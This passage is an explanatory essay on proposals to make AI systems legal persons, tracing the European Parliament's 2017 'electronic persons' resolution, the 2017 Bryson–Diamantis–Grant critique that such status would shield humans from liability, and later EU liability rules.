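# Legal Personhood for AI as a Liability Shield: The 2017 "Synthetic Persons" Argument and the Debate Since

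## Legal persons and the European Parliament's electronic person, 2015 to 2017

Legal personhood for AI is the idea that some AI systems should hold rights and duties in their own name, as companies already do. Most of the debate is about who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian and breaks her hip, leaving her with hospital bills and three months of lost wages. A court could hold liable the firm that built the robot, the firm that wrote its software, the shop that owns it, or the employee who sent it out. If a legislature made the robot a legal person, the court could also hold the robot itself liable.

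In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to look into that last possibility, among several others. Parliament called robots with such a status "electronic persons". Later that year the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that the status would let humans escape responsibility for harm and leave victims with no one to sue. The dispute has continued, and by 2026 some legislatures were banning AI personhood while others were considering companies run by AI agents.

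### The company as a legal person

A legal person is anything the law treats as having rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons, while a company is an artificial person that people create by filing papers. The company can then own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and none of this requires anyone to believe that it thinks or feels.

Suppose three friends each put €10,000 into an ordinary company that runs delivery robots. The business grows a little, and then one of its robots hits the pedestrian. A court awards her €200,000, but the company has only €50,000 in cash and machines. If it has no insurance, she gets the €50,000 and the other €150,000 goes unpaid, because the friends have limited liability. A company's owners lose only what they put into it, however much it owes. Each friend therefore loses €10,000 but keeps their house and savings.

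Lawmakers accept that outcome because few people would invest in a business that could cost them everything they own. It is still a liability shield, meaning an arrangement that keeps a claim from reaching the people who caused or profited from the harm. But a friend who personally steered the robot carelessly can usually still be sued. A court will also sometimes "pierce the veil", which means holding the people behind a company liable, typically because they used its bank account as their own or set it up to avoid a debt. The tests differ from country to country and judges apply them sparingly, so an injured person cannot count on this remedy.

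Two other tools, strict liability and compulsory insurance, deal with different parts of the pedestrian's problem. Ordinarily she has to prove fault, for example that the company skipped the brake checks. Under strict liability she only has to prove that she suffered harm and that the robot caused it. This makes her case easier to win, but winning is worth very little if the company has no money. Compulsory insurance is the usual solution. Car owners must buy cover before they drive, so the person they run over can collect from an insurer even if the driver cannot pay.

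Making the robot a legal person would, on its own, only let her sue the robot. Whether she gets any money would depend on what the robot owns, who insures it, and whether she can still sue the humans behind it.

Legal scholars had been discussing legal personhood for AI for decades before the Parliament took it up. In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, considered two thought experiments, in which an AI serves as a trustee and an AI claims constitutional rights. In 2010 Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues, in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, distinguished three approaches: extending existing law, giving machines limited personhood combined with strict liability, and giving full personhood, which they tied to machines that might one day become self-conscious.

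### From working group to resolution

On 20 January 2015 the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI, which also included members of the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the working group worked on such a request.

The committee's rapporteur (the member who drafts its text) was Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg politician from the Socialists and Democrats group. Her draft report of 31 May, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), started from a gap in the existing rules. Those rules work, she wrote, when the victim can trace the robot's act to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it. The EU's product liability directive of 1985 covers only damage from manufacturing defects,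 and the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If the delivery robot left the factory in perfect order and then learned, over months on busy pavements, that pedestrians usually step aside, there is arguably no defect, and the owner did nothing careless. Delvaux concluded that the law needed rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it did, and that the question of a legal status for robots was growing more urgent.

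The liability gap is narrower than it sounds. Delvaux acknowledged in the same draft that manufacturers, owners or users could be strictly liable, for instance if the law classed the robot as a dangerous object. The pedestrian could then claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless and without the robot being an electronic person.

Delvaux's colleagues sought to change these passages. In the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file of 132 amendments dated 26 October, Gilles Lebreton asked to delete them. Therese Comodini Cachia and Tadeusz Zwiefka proposed rewriting the point to cover the liability of the various actors around the robot when nobody could trace the cause to a particular human. Parliament eventually adopted something very close to their wording. Kaja Kallas proposed saying only that it "might become necessary to assess" a new category for fully autonomous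 robots. Even Delvaux proposed cutting her own line about legal status, though she kept the one about holding machines responsible. Max Andersson raised the case of organisations run by rules encoded in computer programs, with no robot involved, where it was unclear which liability scheme applied, but Parliament left this case out.

The committee voted on 12 January 2017, with 17 of the 21 members present in favour, according to Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics news site. The legal news service Out-Law pointed out that the amended text was not yet public, so journalists relied on the draft from May 2016, which explains some of the later confusion. The Irish Times' *Web Log*, for example, described electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". The committee had removed those words, as shown in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations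 to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, filed on 27 January. In May 2017, Robohub's op-ed *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* called it a great shame that most headlines had been about personhood, when the report had much else to recommend it.

In the plenary debate of 15 February, Delvaux told members that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of assimilating them to humans, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The next day Parliament passed the resolution, after removing a passage on a general basic income and an option that would have helped consumers claim compensation collectively from manufacturers. Delvaux was "disappointed because of the coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Parliament adopted the committee's clause on electronic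 persons unchanged.

Sources disagree on the size of the majority. The European Parliament's legislative record, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, a total of 609. Parliament's press release gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, a total of 604. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) and Agence Europe's bulletin give the same figures as the release, and the broadcaster DW also has 396 to 123. The news outlets presumably took their numbers from the release, so their agreement with it is weak evidence, and the roll call would be needed to settle which count is right. On either count, more than three members voted in favour for each member against.

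The resolution bound no one. No robot gained a status and no manufacturer gained a duty, and the Commission was free to turn the request down as long as it gave its reasons. Delvaux leaned on this point in April 2018, when critics attacked the idea: Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* has her replying that Parliament had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences. (By October 2020 members were asking for something else, a law on claims against the operators of AI systems, in the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).)

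### What changed between the draft and the resolution

The most important change concerns human responsibility. In paragraph 28 of her draft, Delvaux proposed that the greater a robot's learning capability or autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". The one exception was the robot's "teacher", whose responsibility would grow with the length of the robot's education. In the pedestrian's case, if the robot were a simple machine following a fixed route, its maker and owner would be responsible for the broken hip. If it were a sophisticated one that found its own way, their share would be smaller, and the teacher, a fund or the robot would have to cover the rest. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its liability by building a robot that was harder to predict.

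Paragraph 56 of the final text has nearly the same sentence without the middle. More autonomy and longer training now both increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer, and Parliament added that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". This is nearly a reversal, but an unclear one, because Parliament did not define the trainer, who might be the manufacturer, a software contractor or the shop whose pavements the robot learned on. It also kept Delvaux's warning not to confuse skills that come from training with those the robot teaches itself. If the robot taught itself not to stop for pedestrians, paragraph 56 leaves it unclear which human should pay.

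Another change went against victims. Delvaux had wanted strict liability "as a rule", which would have made it easiest to hold a human to account. Members dropped that commitment, even though they strengthened the principle that a human must be responsible. In the final text, Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate whether to use strict liability or a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with the consequences, whether or not that person was negligent.

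Parliament also changed the background reasoning. Delvaux had listed natural persons, legal persons, animals and objects as the categories into which a robot might fall. Parliament cut the list and kept a vaguer question about whether the law needed a new category. She had also written that traditional rules could not "activate a robot's liability", but the final version refers to liability for damage caused by a robot, which could fall on anyone.

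Then there is the list of options. In paragraph 59 the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and named six:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, which producers or owners would have to buy, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund whose purpose would go beyond paying for damage that no insurance covered;
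- (c) limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user, if they pay into a compensation fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a decision on whether to have one general fund or a fund for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay once or periodically;
- (e) an individual registration number for each robot in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits of liability for property damage;
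- (f) "in the long run", a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots as electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they cause.

Option (b) reads oddly because it is half a sentence. In the draft, the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation but also allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations, and payments to robots for their services. Members deleted the second half but left in "not only". Delvaux's draft of option (f) lacked the phrase "in the long run" and gave electronic persons the "specific rights and obligations" that newspapers quoted. Parliament added the phrase and removed the mention of rights, but kept the obligation to pay.

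Before these two cuts, the electronic person was something like a small company, with an income, investments and debts. The resolution left it with only the debts, and Parliament did not explain where it would get the money to pay them. A fund or an insurer could supply the money, since a legislature can combine the options, but that fund or insurer could also pay for damage caused by a robot that was legally property.

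Proposals (c) and (f) are separate. Under (c) alone, the robot's maker pays into a fund and the law caps what the maker owes in return, which limits liability without creating a new legal person. Under (f) alone, the pedestrian could sue the robot, but the maker might remain fully liable too, because Parliament did not specify whether the electronic person's liability would replace that of the humans or add to it. The worry about humans hiding behind robots is strongest if a legislature adopts both proposals, or reads (f) as replacing human liability.

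Parliament did set one limit. Under paragraph 52, which is almost unchanged from the draft, a future law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent", except for damage to property. This protects the pedestrian's claim for her hip but not for her crushed bicycle. The draft repeated the distinction in option (c), which capped only property claims at the limits of the fund. The final version of (c) omits that wording, so readers have to apply paragraph 52 to it themselves. The phrase "sole grounds" also leaves some room for a cap based on another reason, such as the maker's contribution to a fund.

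Paragraph 52 also concerns only how much she may claim. If a court awards her €200,000 against an electronic person that has €50,000, her claim is intact but she is still €150,000 short, just as she was with the three friends' company. To cover such a shortfall, Parliament called for the more familiar tools of obligatory insurance and a fund behind it. It did so in the annex, which set out what the Commission's proposal should contain and did not mention electronic persons.

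## The 2017 case against making AI a legal person

Parliament had given the electronic person a duty to pay but no money. In *Of, For, and By the People*, published online in September 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that legislatures should not create such a person. They accepted that a legislature could do so, but said that humans would lose legal protection and that no moral reason was strong enough to make up for the loss.

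### Rights and duties on paper

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant start by calling legal personhood a fiction. A legal system makes something a person by deciding to give it rights and duties, and the thing's own nature does not settle whether it is a person. One unusual example is the Bank for International Settlements, which a group of governments founded in 1930 as a company with shareholders that was also a person under international law. Some of those involved doubted that this was legally possible, so they gave the bank a status in Swiss law too, although Swiss law did not govern its most important business. By the same reasoning, a legal system can make a delivery robot a person, whether or not the robot is conscious.

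A legal person can also have some rights and duties without having others. American companies have nearly every constitutional right, but they cannot refuse to incriminate themselves at a criminal trial. In 1948 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim against a state. The court answered that the UN could, but that it did not therefore have the same rights and duties as a state. Bryson and her co-authors conclude that a legislature should decide on each right and duty separately. If it simply declares robots to be legal persons, the courts will struggle to work out which rights and duties they have.

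Finally, a right or duty can exist in law but have no effect in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives the country's ecosystem a right to respect. The ecosystem cannot enforce that right itself, so the constitution gives everyone in Ecuador standing to enforce it in court. In 2011 private citizens used this standing to stop the provincial government of Loja from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed.

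The UN had the opposite problem. It could sue from the late 1940s, but its responsibility for its own breaches was not confirmed for about another half-century, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant found there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. A defendant like that would be worse for the pedestrian with the broken hip than the three friends' company, which could at least be made to appear in court.

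The 2017 article also mentions the Ganges and the Yamuna as natural features with legal personhood. In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the rivers legal persons with "all corresponding rights, duties and liabilities of a living person", according to the legal publisher SCC Online. It also appointed three officials to act as the rivers' parents. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling on 7 July, as Down To Earth reported in *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna living entities*. The article appeared two months later but does not mention the stay.

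One of the Uttarakhand government's main objections was that nobody knew who would have to pay people harmed by floods, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench. Newsweek Pakistan's *Top court suspends lower court order* reports that the state asked whether it or the rivers' custodians would be liable if the family of someone who had drowned filed a claim. The Supreme Court did not necessarily agree about liability, since a stay only suspends a ruling and the government had also objected that the rivers flow through other states. Still, the High Court had given the rivers a full set of legal rights and duties at once, and in less than four months a government was in court asking who would pay. This is better evidence for the 2017 paper's warning than some of the precedents the paper discusses at length.

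### Whether anyone owes a robot the status

Whether the law should create electronic persons depends on what the law is for. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant propose that a legal system has three purposes:

1. to advance the material interests of the persons it recognises;
2. to turn sufficiently weighty moral rights and obligations into legal ones;
3. to prefer humans when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty moral rights of another kind of entity.

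They admit that the last of these is speciesism, but a mild kind because it only breaks ties. As worded, it could still let a robot's moral claim prevail over a human's if the robot's were much weightier.

The second purpose would give robots a route to personhood if they had moral rights, but the authors doubt that they do. People disagree about what gives anything moral rights. Consciousness is a popular candidate, but scholars use the word for several different things, and in 2017 there was no wide agreement that any robot met a plausible test. The authors add that nobody has to build a robot that would meet one. AI does not inevitably become like a human adult, so a society could ban such robots, as it might ban human cloning, or confine them to small one-off projects and keep them off the market.

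This advice is reasonable before anyone has built such a machine, but less helpful afterwards. If a company ignores the ban and builds a machine that suffers, the company's choice does not weaken the machine's claim, just as parents' choice to have children does not weaken the children's claims. Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the cases differ because people design artefacts deliberately, whereas parents cannot choose the basic social motives their children share with other primates. That difference is real, but it affects who is to blame for the machine's existence, not what anyone owes the machine.

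The 2017 article also argues that even a robot with moral rights would not automatically become a legal person, because lawmakers would first have to check whether its rights conflicted with those of existing persons. The case against legal personhood therefore rests mainly on the practical harms.

### Humans hiding behind robots

The main abuse Bryson, Diamantis and Grant predict is that firms would use robots as liability shields. A firm that wants to do something likely to end in a lawsuit could have a robot do it. If the law makes the robot liable in the firm's place, the victims can sue only the robot. They expect that firms would design robots for this purpose.

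Courts could respond by piercing the veil, but they may have no rule that lets them do so for a new kind of legal person. The paper cites one case in which a tribunal reached the people behind a legal person and another in which the judges refused to.

In 1795 the State of New York promised to pay the Cayuga Nation, a Native American people, $1,800 a year forever. The Cayugas split around the time of the War of 1812, and from 1811 New York paid only those living in the United States. Britain later claimed a share for those in Canada, and the claim went to arbitration. The nation existed as a legal unit only in New York law, but the tribunal was applying international law. In 1926 it based its decision on the individual Cayugas rather than the nation and awarded $100,000. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant stress that the treaty behind the arbitration required the arbitrators to apply equity, meaning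 general principles of fairness, as well as international law. They warn that without such a clause, a judge might be unable to reach the humans behind a robot.

The award, published by the United Nations, gives this warning only modest support. The arbitrators wrote that the equity clause gave them "the more warrant" for looking behind the legal person, so the clause was only part of their reasoning. They also held that they did not need this reasoning, because the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, already obliged the United States to restore the Canadian Cayugas' share. The pedestrian's case is also harder, because the arbitrators looked behind the nation to pay people, while the pedestrian needs a court to look behind the robot and make people pay.

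The International Tin Council is a much closer match. Its members were twenty-three states and the European Economic Community, and its job was to steady the price of tin. The article says that the members wanted to corner the market, but the judges did not describe it that way. The Council's manager used the members' contributions and borrowed money to buy tin when the price fell to an agreed floor. In October 1985 the Council announced that it could not pay its debts. A British minister told Parliament the following March that its gross commitments exceeded £800 million (Hansard, 1986). Brokers and banks sued the member states and lost.

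Lord Templeman gave the reasons in the House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). A British order of 1972 had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". That made it a separate person from its members, and in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it. Lord Griffiths agreed with regret, because he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice", which governments would have to put right through diplomacy. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear the same result with a robot in place of the Council and the robot's makers in place of the states. Lawmakers would create a new kind of person without thinking about its debts, and judges would refuse to fill the gap.

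But Lord Templeman also said that Parliament could have made the member states liable for the Council's debts, though the 1972 order did not do so. The case is therefore a strong warning against creating a legal person by a statute that doesn't specify who else must pay its debts. It also suggests a remedy, which is to specify this in the statute.

The creditors' position was also less hopeless than the article suggests. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant write that nobody could sue the Council in an English court, but its immunity had exceptions, including one for enforcing certain arbitration awards. The broker J. H. Rayner had already won an award against the Council, though it remained unpaid. Diplomacy, which the authors mention only as a possibility, did produce some money. Hansard (1990) records a settlement of £182.5 million, payable on 30 March 1990, of which Britain would contribute up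 to £31.79 million. The 36 creditors got slightly more than a third of what they had first demanded, according to The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance*. The pedestrian could not count on governments to step in like this.

Lord Templeman pointed out that traders who deal with a corporation can ask its members for guarantees, and that they bear the risk if they don't. The pedestrian also differs from the brokers in that she had no chance to ask. But she can claim, without relying on a contract, that the maker built the robot badly or that the shop used it carelessly. Neither claim requires a court to pierce a veil. Electronic personhood would endanger those claims only if the statute removed them or a court read it as doing so.

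### Robots with nobody behind them

Veil piercing works only if a court can find a person behind the legal entity. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also worry about a robot that no human directs once it is running, because a court would then find no one in charge. They worry too that robots would have rights against humans without enforceable duties in return, although Parliament had already dropped the mention of rights.

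They say that a robot of this kind could be held accountable only if there were a workable procedure for suing it and it were able to pay, and they doubt both. A company has people who can answer a claim and instruct lawyers. A robot might represent itself one day, but they expected robots to end up in disputes well before they could argue a case. It might hire a lawyer instead, but then it would need money. The law could require its makers to put money into an account, but the first accident might empty it and leave nothing for the second victim. A human who cannot pay can still apologise or go to jail, but neither means much for a robot.

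These doubts are fair if the robot is the only possible defendant, but it rarely would be. Somebody built the robot, sold it and switched it on, and a legislature can make any of those people strictly liable whether or not they were directing it at the time. The 2017 paper points out that you can sue a dog's owner if the dog bites you. It also quotes the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which puts the legal duties on the person using an autonomous weapon and never on the weapon. The manual adds that the person's duty may be greater when the weapon is more sophisticated, the opposite of what Delvaux had proposed for robots in her draft.

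Insurance is also a familiar solution to the problem of an electronic person's empty account, since an insurer can pay the second victim as well as the first. Parliament had listed compulsory insurance first among the options in paragraph 59. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant quote the electronic-person option from that list but do not discuss the insurance options or paragraph 52, which limits how far a victim's damages can be restricted.

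### Whether "never" follows

The article concludes that synthetic entities must "never become persons, either in law or fact". Earlier, though, it allows that "very careful planning" might produce ways of holding robots to account. If so, its argument supports something like "not yet" or "not without safeguards". The article doesn't show that no version of the status could ever be worth having, as it would need to do to justify "never".

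Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's own point that legal personhood is divisible, so that lawmakers can grant some rights and duties without others, complicates their argument. Suppose a statute makes the delivery robot a legal person with a single duty, to pay for the damage it causes, and requires it to carry €1 million of insurance, without reducing anyone else's liability. The pedestrian can now sue the robot, its maker and the shop. So legal personhood for AI need not be a liability shield, but it becomes one when lawmakers combine it with a limit on what humans owe. Bryson and her co-authors write that a full treatment would go through the possible rights and duties one at a time, but they chose to raise a general warning instead.

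One reply to the divisibility objection is that it is naive about politics. The article predicts that people will try to exploit the status for selfish ends, and once electronic persons exist, manufacturers could lobby to reduce their own liability. That seems plausible, but it is a forecast about legislatures, and the article offers little evidence for it. A better reply is that the status may have little use. If the maker stays liable and an insurer pays, an injured pedestrian gains very little from being able to sue the robot as well. The objection shows that the status could be harmless, but its supporters still have to show that it would be useful, as they have since tried to do.

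The article also misreads the resolution in one place. Its notes 3 and 4 attribute two passages to the "Final Motion", but the wording comes from Delvaux's draft of May 2016. One of the passages calls it a "fundamental question" whether robots should have a legal status. The main text treats those words as a sign that Parliament was still open to legal personality, although members had removed them. The electronic-person option did survive, so the article was still opposing a real proposal, but Parliament was less keen on the idea than the article suggests.

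### Bryson's argument from deterrence

In July 2018 someone emailed Bryson to ask which safeguards would make electronic persons accountable. She replied in a blog post that the whole point of the article was that there is "no way" to ensure accountability. That claim is stronger than the article's, and her reason for it was largely new. The article is mostly about whether victims could get a remedy, but in the post she argued that the law works mainly by dissuading people from doing wrong, and that no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system. She said a programmer can easily write a program that says "Don't put me in jail!" but cannot make it dread losing status and years of a short life as a human does.

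Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, a longer version of the post, adds a thought experiment. Suppose engineers fit a robot with a bomb and a timer that sets it off whenever the robot has been alone for five minutes. Isolation would then be far more destructive for the robot than for a human, but the robot need not behave any differently. She asks which other part of a smartphone would know or care if you added the same device to it. Companies don't feel anything either, but she thinks fines work on them to the extent that the humans in control suffer.

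This is more convincing for a phone than for a system that plans ahead. A trading program designed to maximise its balance would count an expected fine as a cost and might avoid it, without dreading anything. Bryson partly concedes this in the 2020 chapter, where she says that a robot able to reason about its new situation might change its plans, depending on its goals. If the aim of a penalty is to change behaviour, that may be enough. She could answer that a human chose those goals and should therefore pay, but that argument is about who ought to be responsible, not whether an AI system can respond to penalties.

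In the same chapter she accepts that a machine with property could "in some sense compensate" its victims. Compensation matters most to the pedestrian, since €200,000 pays the same hospital bills whether it comes from a robot's insurer or anyone else. Deterrence matters more to people who might be hit later. If the robot's fund pays for every accident and the maker loses nothing, the maker has little reason to improve the brakes, unless the insurer charges it more after each crash. So even a well-funded electronic person could leave the streets more dangerous, a problem that the 2017 article hardly considers. Bryson calls an AI system that is legally responsible for itself "the ultimate shell company", meaning the extreme case of a company that exists so that nobody else has to pay.

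She also suspected that European car makers had lobbied for the idea. Apple and Google were rich enough to accept full liability for their driverless cars, she wrote, and the European firms were worried about competing with them. She called this probable but gave no evidence.

She would instead punish whoever chooses to let the system run on its own. Developers would have to document how they built and trained it, and the system would keep a log of what it perceived and decided. Courts could use that log much as they use a company's accounts. In a piece for the United Nations University, she argues that complexity is no excuse, because societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, even though the brains of the people in them are far harder to inspect than an AI system.

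A log could help the pedestrian a good deal by showing that the robot detected her and kept going, or that the shop had turned off a safety setting. It would be just as useful if the robot were property. But it would not help her collect damages from a company with no money or insurance. Bryson acknowledges that ordinary shell companies already cause this problem, and increasingly often.

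## The European Union's rejection of electronic personhood and the replies of its defenders, 2018 to 2026

The French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans advised the EU against electronic personhood before Bryson, Diamantis and Grant did. In October 2016, while members of Parliament were still amending Delvaux's draft, she delivered a study that the legal affairs committee had commissioned, calling the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Parliament kept the option anyway, as Out-Law pointed out.

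Nevejans gave two reasons why the status could not work. If a human still directs the delivery robot, making it a person is just a roundabout way of reaching that human. If no human directs it, a machine with no will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible and likely to remain so for a long time. Neither reason is quite convincing. Companies also have humans behind them, but their legal personhood is still useful because it separates the company's money from its owners' money. And Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who wanted the same outcome as Nevejans, thought that a legislature could make a robot a legal person whether or not it was conscious. Nevejans made a better practical point, that insurance for robots, perhaps with a compensation fund, would do far more for victims. Delvaux's list already included both measures.

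### Objections from bishops, barristers and roboticists

The EU's Catholic bishops advised against robot personhood in a public consultation in April 2017, according to COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges?*. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, also rejected the idea, at least for the next 10 to 15 years, in a consultation response. It thought existing European transport and insurance law gave legislators enough to build on.

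The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, debated the question on 31 May 2017. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) had told readers to expect conflicting views. The EESC adopted its opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the same day. In a position paper based on its opinions, the EESC (2019) opposed any legal personality for robots or AI because it would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". It also warned of opportunities for abuse and of moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Bryson made a similar argument from deterrence in 2018.

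By the spring of 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics. Nevejans explained in a call for signatures, SIDO's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, that she feared the strategy would include personhood for robots. Her open letter of 5 April had 156 signatories at first, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories worked in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics. They called robot personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", Cuddy reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*.

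The signatories said that supporters of the electronic person had wrongly assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. They blamed this mistake on science fiction, sensational press reports and an inflated view of what robots could do. In the text reproduced in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they then considered three existing kinds of legal status and rejected each.

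They wrote that if lawmakers modelled a robot's legal status on that of a human being, the robot would acquire human rights such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This is their weakest objection, because Parliament had already removed the mention of rights, and a legislature can give a robot a duty to pay without giving it citizenship.

The signatories rejected the company as a model because a company needs humans to represent and direct it, and they said a robot has none. But a statute could require every robot to have a human representative, as the Uttarakhand court did when it appointed officials to act for rivers. Finally, the signatories rejected the trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another. They thought it was too complicated, would still need a human trustee, and would not settle who was liable.

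These objections do not include the shield argument, though it appeared in the press coverage. Gizmodo reported that critics expected the law to let manufacturers "off the liability hook".

### The Commission's experts on the driverless car

The Commission published its strategy on 25 April 2018 and sought advice from outside experts, including two independent groups that opposed AI personhood the following year. In June 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. One recommendation, as summarised in ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, was to "refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots". Catelijne Muller, a founder of ALLAI who contributed to the recommendations, had also drafted the EESC's 2017 opinion.

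In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* gave fuller reasons for rejecting electronic personhood. It accepted that a legal person could in theory have duties without rights. But it argued that a duty to pay damages is useless unless the debtor owns something, so somebody would have to give the robot money.

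They then imagined a law that made a driverless car liable in place of its operator. Someone would have to insure the car or give it assets. If the money ran short, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car and ask courts to pierce an "electronic veil". If there was enough money, victims would get what they already got under ordinary insurance, and the car's personhood would be "a mere formality".

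This argument is better than any in the open letter because it applies to a well-designed electronic person as well as a badly designed one. The pedestrian would receive no more from a fully insured delivery robot than from the shop with the same policy. But the experts confined their conclusion to liability and took no position on whether an AI system could, for example, sit on a company's board.

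The experts preferred strict liability for the "operator", the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from it. They named AI-driven delivery robots as candidates for this rule, at least where other people are exposed to the risk. The pedestrian's case may involve two operators, the shop that decides when and where the robot goes and a software firm that keeps updating its maps and its driving. The experts would hold whichever had more control strictly liable.

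They also proposed rules for cases where the evidence is poor. Several firms might together have supplied the robot's sensors, software and navigation. If the pedestrian could show that one of these components caused the crash in a way that made its supplier liable, but not which one, every firm would be liable to her for the whole amount. If the robot should have kept a log and didn't, a court would presume in her favour whatever the log was needed to prove, unless the other side disproved it. Bryson had also wanted logs, and this rule would give firms a reason to keep them.

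### Parliament's answer to untraceable causes

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider electronic persons. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution on liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In that resolution, Parliament found that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" and wanted any reform to begin by making clear that they have none.

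Members of the European Parliament rejected electronic personhood while accepting much of the premise that the open letter had called false. They thought it could be "very difficult or even impossible" to trace a harmful act by an AI system back to human input or a design decision. Parliament wanted to make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, whether or not the harm could be traced to a particular decision. Many countries already apply this kind of liability to cars and animals.

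Under this plan the pedestrian would have to show that the shop's robot injured her, but she would not need to find the faulty line of code. If the software firm was also an operator, she could collect the whole €200,000 from either firm, and the two would then divide the bill according to how much control each had. If the robot counted as high-risk, the shop would have to carry insurance and could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful.

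But strict liability would apply mainly to systems on an official list of high-risk AI. For other systems, a court would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care. Suppose the delivery robot is not on the list, the shop was careful and the robot left the factory in good order. The pedestrian might then get nothing, which is the gap Delvaux had started from in 2016. Parliament left a narrow exception for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm.

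Parliament also wanted to cap the liability of operators of high-risk systems under the new rules at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The cap would not affect the pedestrian's €200,000, but it could limit compensation for someone who needed lifelong care. Although members had rejected electronic persons, they still proposed a modest liability shield, this time for humans and companies directly.

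### What became law

The 2020 resolution, like the one in 2017, was only a request. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which was weaker than Parliament had wanted. It would have made fault easier to prove in national courts but would not have made operators strictly liable. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The pedestrian's claim against the shop therefore still depends on the law of the country where the robot hit her.

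The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 rules for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. This narrows the gap that Delvaux found in the 1985 rules, because a manufacturer can no longer avoid liability simply by showing that a robot had no defect when it left the factory. If the technology is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume either one if it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or, failing that, certain other firms in the supply chain.

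The directive covers the robot's makers and sellers but not its users, and it does not require anyone to buy insurance. The EU has therefore enacted about half of what Parliament proposed in 2020. If the maker goes bankrupt, the pedestrian can still go uncompensated, whether or not the robot is a legal person.

No evidence shows that the 2017 paper influenced these decisions. In their discussion of legal personality, the liability experts cite the open letter and several legal scholars, but not Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. Parliament's 2020 resolution lists Nevejans's study and the experts' report among its background documents, but not the paper. These omissions are only weak evidence that the paper had no influence, because politicians and experts read more than they cite. The dates are stronger evidence, because Nevejans, the bishops and the EESC had all taken their positions before the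 paper appeared in September 2017. The EU could easily have reached the same result without it.

### One defendant instead of many

A month after the 2020 vote, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued on the European Law Blog that Parliament had analysed the problem well but drawn the wrong conclusion. They wanted a "digital person" closely modelled on the company and run by humans. They pointed out that companies have no conscience either, so an AI system's lack of one is no reason to refuse it personhood, a point Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would agree with.

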